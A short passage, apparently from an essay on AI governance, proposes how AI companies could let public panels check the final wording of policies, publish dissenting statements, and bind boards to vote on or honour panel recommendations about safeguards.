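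The company should also show the participants the final wording, because a researcher can think a rule reflects their views when it misses what they meant. OpenAI's survey did not include this step. Participants who object should be able to publish a statement beside the policy.

None of this forces a company to follow a panel's advice, but a company could promise that its board will not loosen a particular safeguard unless the panel agrees. A company unwilling to give the public that much power could still promise that its board will vote on each recommendation within a fixed time and explain any refusal.
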